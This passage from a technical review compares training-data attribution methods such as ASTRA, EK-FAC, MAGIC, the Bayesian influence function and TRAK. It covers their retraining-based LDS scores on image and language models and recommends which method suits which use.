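A better attribution method can reduce only the first part. The variance comes from the seed, and no prediction based on the data alone can remove it. One remedy is to average the outcomes over seeds and test how well the method predicts the mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For GPT-2, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 models, ten for each of their 100 subsets. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the starting weights and the order of the data, which makes the variance zero, and test how well the method predicts the outcome of that particular training run.

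### Results on image and tabular data

The following scores are all LDS values, but they come from tests with different targets.

| Test | Data removed | Treatment of seeds | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | 50% | averaged | ASTRA, averaged over models: 0.6; EK-FAC: 0.25 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, *MAGIC* | 1% | fixed | MAGIC: 0.96; existing methods: 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned, *MAGIC* | 1% | fixed | MAGIC: 0.97; existing methods: no better than chance |
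| Pythia-14M, fine-tuned, Kreer and colleagues | 50% | one run per subset | EK-FAC: 0.221; gradient similarity: 0.198; BIF: 0.110 |

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA, which refines the EK-FAC answer, on GPT-2 and on networks trained on two tabular and three image datasets. They used the same damping for ASTRA and EK-FAC. The LDS for ASTRA was about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging its scores over models with different seeds often raised it to 0.6. The gain over EK-FAC was largest for the convolutional ResNet-9. This may be because, for convolutional layers, EK-FAC also assumes that gradients at different positions in the image are uncorrelated and have the same statistics. Some of the difference between 0.6 and 0.25 may come from averaging over models rather than from the better inverse.

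Averaging also helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC. On one dataset of clothing images, the advantage of the accurate inverse became much clearer after averaging. Wang and colleagues suggest that different errors limit the score in different settings. If the main problem is that training could have ended in different minima, a better inverse for one model will not help much without averaging over several models.

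Wang and co-authors also applied ASTRA to SOURCE, which follows the training run in segments, and the scores improved in most settings. One of their tests suits SOURCE: a network trained for only three epochs on images with 30% random labels. TRAK and TracIn did worse than these methods in most settings. The co-authors include Juhan Bae and Roger Grosse, who also worked on SOURCE and on EK-FAC for language models, so they know the baselines well, but the comparison is not independent.

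*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) provides some independent support. In a controlled classification task, Hong found that better Hessian approximations consistently improved influence scores. This was not obvious in advance, because influence functions rest on assumptions that neural networks violate. Hong also measured how much each step of the approximation affects accuracy.

MAGIC scored much higher than the other methods, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that its predictions were also close to the true losses in absolute terms. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them on the same plot. The averages are over 50 test images for ResNet-9 and 32 exam questions for Gemma-2B. They also tested GPT-2 on 50 text samples, and MAGIC again did best.

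These scores are not directly comparable with ASTRA's. TRAK is designed to predict the average over seeds, but this test used a fixed seed. Ilyas co-authored TRAK, so he had no obvious reason to make that baseline look bad. The test also removed only 1% of the data, and a derivative is most accurate for such small changes. MAGIC's LDS declined as the share removed rose to 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom note that MAGIC's predictions could be averaged over seeds to predict the mean outcome, which would allow a fair comparison with ASTRA.

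MAGIC works only if small changes in the weights of the examples don't make the derivative change wildly. Many standard training procedures fail this condition and need to be modified. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then ignore the effect of the data in those steps. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. Fifty queries would take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs, enough to retrain on that many subsets and measure the outcomes directly.

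Kreer and colleagues compared the Bayesian influence function (BIF) with EK-FAC on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. They retrained the network on 100 random subsets, measured the loss on all 10,000 test images, and repeated the experiment five times. The BIF did slightly better than EK-FAC when they attributed to a small part of the training set and slightly worse for larger parts, where the difference was within the margin of error. Both did better than gradient similarity and TRAK, but TRAK used only one model here, and Park and colleagues designed it to average over several.

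The LDS varied substantially between the five repetitions, but the scores for the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity rose and fell together. This would be expected if much of the variation came from noise in the retrained models, which all the methods shared. A bad training run can raise the loss on many test images at once, so averaging over 10,000 queries doesn't remove the noise. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

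Some details of this experiment make the absolute scores hard to interpret:

- The model that supplied the scores had trained for eight epochs, but the retrained models trained for only one.
- Kreer and colleagues varied the BIF's settings and computed the LDS for each combination, but gave EK-FAC a fixed damping. The LDS was stable across settings when they discarded the first 100 draws, but the settings listed for the main experiment discard none.
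- The LDS formula in their appendix correlates predictions with outcomes across the queries within each subset, instead of across the subsets for each query. Such a test would depend heavily on which test images are difficult. This may be only a slip in the notation, but if they calculated the scores this way, one cannot compare them with LDS values from other papers.

Since the same retrained models served every method, these problems matter less for the finding that the BIF and EK-FAC performed about equally well.

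### Results on language models

The retraining tests on language models all use fine-tuning, because pretraining a large model hundreds of times would take far too much computation. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small model, on 100 random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia passages. The BIF's best LDS from a wide search over settings was 0.110, which was half that of EK-FAC and also lower than that of gradient similarity. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close the gap. The same search could not be run on a model that is too large to retrain, so the BIF might do worse there.

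EK-FAC scored only slightly higher than gradient similarity in this test (0.221 versus 0.198), and the standard deviations were more than 0.1, so it is unclear whether EK-FAC's curvature estimate helped at all. The earlier validation by Grosse and colleagues doesn't settle this, because they checked EK-FAC's scores against the proximal objective rather than against retraining.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found poor performance in most. They give three reasons: the inverse Hessian is hard to approximate in large language models, fine-tuning may not have converged, and a change in the weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in the model's behaviour. They consider the last reason the most fundamental, because better computation would not fix it.

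The results for MAGIC suggest that approximation is the larger problem, at least in some cases. On Gemma-2B, with a fine-tuning set of about 300,000 examples, TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance, while the exact derivative through training predicted the losses almost perfectly. A derivative-based score can therefore work for a two-billion-parameter language model. But the test predicted only the loss on exam questions, so it is evidence against the third reason only as far as that reason concerns loss. Li and colleagues are right that behaviour can differ from loss. For instance, removing some examples might raise the probability that a model refuses a request from 0.1 to 0.4. The loss on the refusal would change a lot, but the model's most likely answer might still be to comply.

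*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, covers three practical uses: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased data, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best on all three, and simple baselines without attribution sometimes did well enough. The results also depended on the design of the evaluation. In fact tracing, for instance, a method can score well by finding texts that share words with the query, which *DATE-LM* tries to correct for.

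Keyword search is a strong baseline for the same reason, as Chang and colleagues found with BM25. A text may state a fact that the model learned from thousands of other texts instead. Someone who only wants a source for the claim may not care whether the model learned it from that text.

### Why the rankings disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests measure. A method that predicts one run well may not predict the average over seeds well, and the attribution scores that work best for removing half the data can be wrong for removing one example. Even in the same kind of test, a method's results can change with the size of the subsets. Kreer and colleagues found that every method's LDS rose when they attributed to a smaller part of the data, whereas MAGIC's fell when a larger share was removed. One reason for the rise may be that random removals from a small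 set produce larger relative changes, which are easier to distinguish from noise. With a fixed seed there is no such noise, and larger removals only make the linear approximation worse.

Methods also differ in how one can choose their settings. ASTRA minimises a known quadratic function, so Wang and colleagues could choose the solver's step size from that function, without retraining any models. The BIF has no equivalent check, because its inverse temperature and localizing penalty help define the posterior it samples. If researchers choose these settings by their LDS, they have partly fitted the method to the test. Damping raises the same problem for influence functions. A fair comparison would use one group of retrained models to choose all the settings and another to compute the reported scores.

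Results also depend on how much computation a method uses, such as whether TRAK or ASTRA uses a single model or averages over many. A comparison at equal computation would also have to fix the number of queries, since EK-FAC can reuse one fit for thousands of queries while MAGIC has to repeat its backward pass for each one.

### Which method suits which use

MAGIC has the best evidence for explaining a single training run, provided the run can be repeated exactly and there are only a few queries. The evidence so far comes from the team that developed it and covers small, random removals of training data. Removing an entire data source is a much larger and less random change, so a developer who wants to know whether a model would have behaved differently without one should check MAGIC's answer by retraining.

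ASTRA is the better choice for deciding which data to leave out of the next training run, because that run will have a different seed and ASTRA's test scores are averaged over seeds. Hong's results independently support the claim that a more accurate Hessian helps. If training stops well before convergence, it makes sense to combine ASTRA with SOURCE. EK-FAC is a reasonable compromise when there are many queries, though it appears to lose a lot of accuracy on convolutional networks.

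No comparable evidence from retraining exists for the pretraining data of a large language model. EK-FAC and TrackStar can suggest passages worth reading, and training the model further on those passages can test whether they affect its answer. BM25 is better for finding a text that states a particular fact, and it takes far less computation.

None of these methods reliably predicts what deleting a single example would do to a newly trained neural network. Mlodozeniec and colleagues got the most encouraging result, on the Concrete dataset, but it required a small network and averaging over hundreds of seeds. Training many models on random subsets, as Feldman and Zhang did, is safer for examples that matter enough to justify the computation, provided those examples have no near-duplicates.

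The BIF was as accurate as EK-FAC on one image network but less accurate on a small language model, so accuracy is not yet a reason to prefer it. It is more attractive for questions about individual tokens, because EK-FAC needs a separate pass for each token of the completion. The retraining tests only evaluated scores for whole images and passages, so they don't show how accurate the token-level scores are.
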